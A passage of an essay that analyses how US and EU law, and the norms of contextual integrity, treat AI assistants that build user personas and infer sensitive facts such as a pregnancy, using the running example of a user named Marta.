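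In the United States, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies to provide information, including how they use and share what people tell the chatbots, but did not accuse them of wrongdoing. In an earlier case, the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. The same remedy could apply to a model trained on personas, and it would cost a provider far more than most fines. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also regulates companion chatbots but doesn't limit what a provider may infer. It deals mainly with disclosing that the user is talking to a machine, responding to suicidal thoughts and protecting minors.

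### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, giving people much weaker control over the conclusions companies draw than over the facts people supply. In *YS* (2014), for example, the Court of Justice held that an immigration applicant had a right to see the facts in his file but not the legal analysis based on them.

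They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that companies use for important decisions although they are hard to verify. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to justify three things. Afterwards, people could challenge the result. Marta's persona shows how this would work:

| What the company must justify | The inference that Marta is pregnant |
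|---|---|
| Why these data are an acceptable basis for the inference | Hard to justify, because she shared them to get unrelated tasks done |
| Why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose | Plausible for advice about a painkiller, but not for advice about a promotion |
| Whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable | Unknown until the provider measures how often such guesses are right |

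The third requirement would change providers' behaviour most, because false guesses are common when an attribute is rare. A provider would have to test how accurately its system infers pregnancy before letting it record that a user is pregnant.

To meet this requirement, the provider would need to know which users are pregnant so that it could measure how often its guesses are right. It could test the guesses on volunteers, but they may differ from other users. A strict accuracy rule might also encourage providers to collect more data, since guesses are usually better with a fuller history. The first two requirements have to limit that collection, because an accurate guess can be just as intrusive as a wrong one.

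Mainz offers a more basic objection. He says that his Inference Principle has direct implications for the debate that Wachter and Mittelstadt started, to the extent that law should reflect morality. If nobody violates privacy by drawing a conclusion from legitimately obtained facts, there is no moral right for the law to protect. But a legislature can have other reasons to regulate inferences, such as preventing discrimination or keeping people willing to ask about their health.

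Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors, and held that creating and sharing information is speech. A provider could argue that a law against making certain inferences restricts its speech in the same way. A law restricting how companies use an inference, for example to deny someone a flat, would be easier to defend.

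The proposal is also less urgent in Europe than it was in 2019. The Court has since held that data indirectly revealing a sensitive attribute are protected, even if the inference is false, and that people can demand real explanations of automated decisions. The remaining gap is inferences outside the special categories. A persona that describes someone as afraid of failure or careless with money could embarrass them or affect how others treat them, but Article 9 usually would not cover it.

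### Where lawful and norm-respecting differ

The table compares likely legal results with the earlier verdicts under contextual integrity, assuming that the provider describes its practices in a privacy policy and that Marta hasn't changed any settings. No court has ruled on a persona of this kind.

| Practice | EU law | California law | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona of response preferences only | Probably lawful, with a right to object | Lawful | Justified |
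| Unrestricted persona, including the pregnancy | Unlawful without explicit consent | Probably lawful, unless users would not reasonably expect it | Unjustified breach |
| Training a shared model on unrestricted personas | Unlawful for sensitive attributes without explicit consent, and disputed for the rest | Probably lawful, with the same exception | Unjustified breach |
| Choosing advertisements in the assistant from memories | Requires consent | Mostly lawful, though she can limit the use of sensitive information | Breach without specific, free consent |

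The law and the norms differ most in California, where a provider can probably do several things by default that break the norms under which Marta wrote her messages. To limit this, she would have to suspect that the persona exists, ask to see it and then restrict its use. Someone who can't predict what a model will infer has little reason to suspect that a persona exists.

EU law comes closer to privacy norms, but a provider can still breach those norms with explicit consent. Suppose Marta agrees to let the assistant "use sensitive information to personalise your experience" because she wants it to remember an allergy. A regulator might accept that as explicit consent if the notice was clear enough, but she would still be surprised to learn that the assistant had combined her budget and her search for a flat to infer a pregnancy. Consent would match the norms better if the request included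 an example of such an inference.

European law can also forbid what most people would accept. Marta might ask the assistant to remember her partner's nut allergy so that it can suggest suitable recipes. But the allergy is his health data, he hasn't consented to the provider storing it, and Marta can't consent for him. The GDPR exempts her use of the information at home, but not the provider's. A strict reading would therefore prohibit the provider from storing the allergy, even though doing so protects him. In California, the provider could probably store both the allergy and the guess about her pregnancy.
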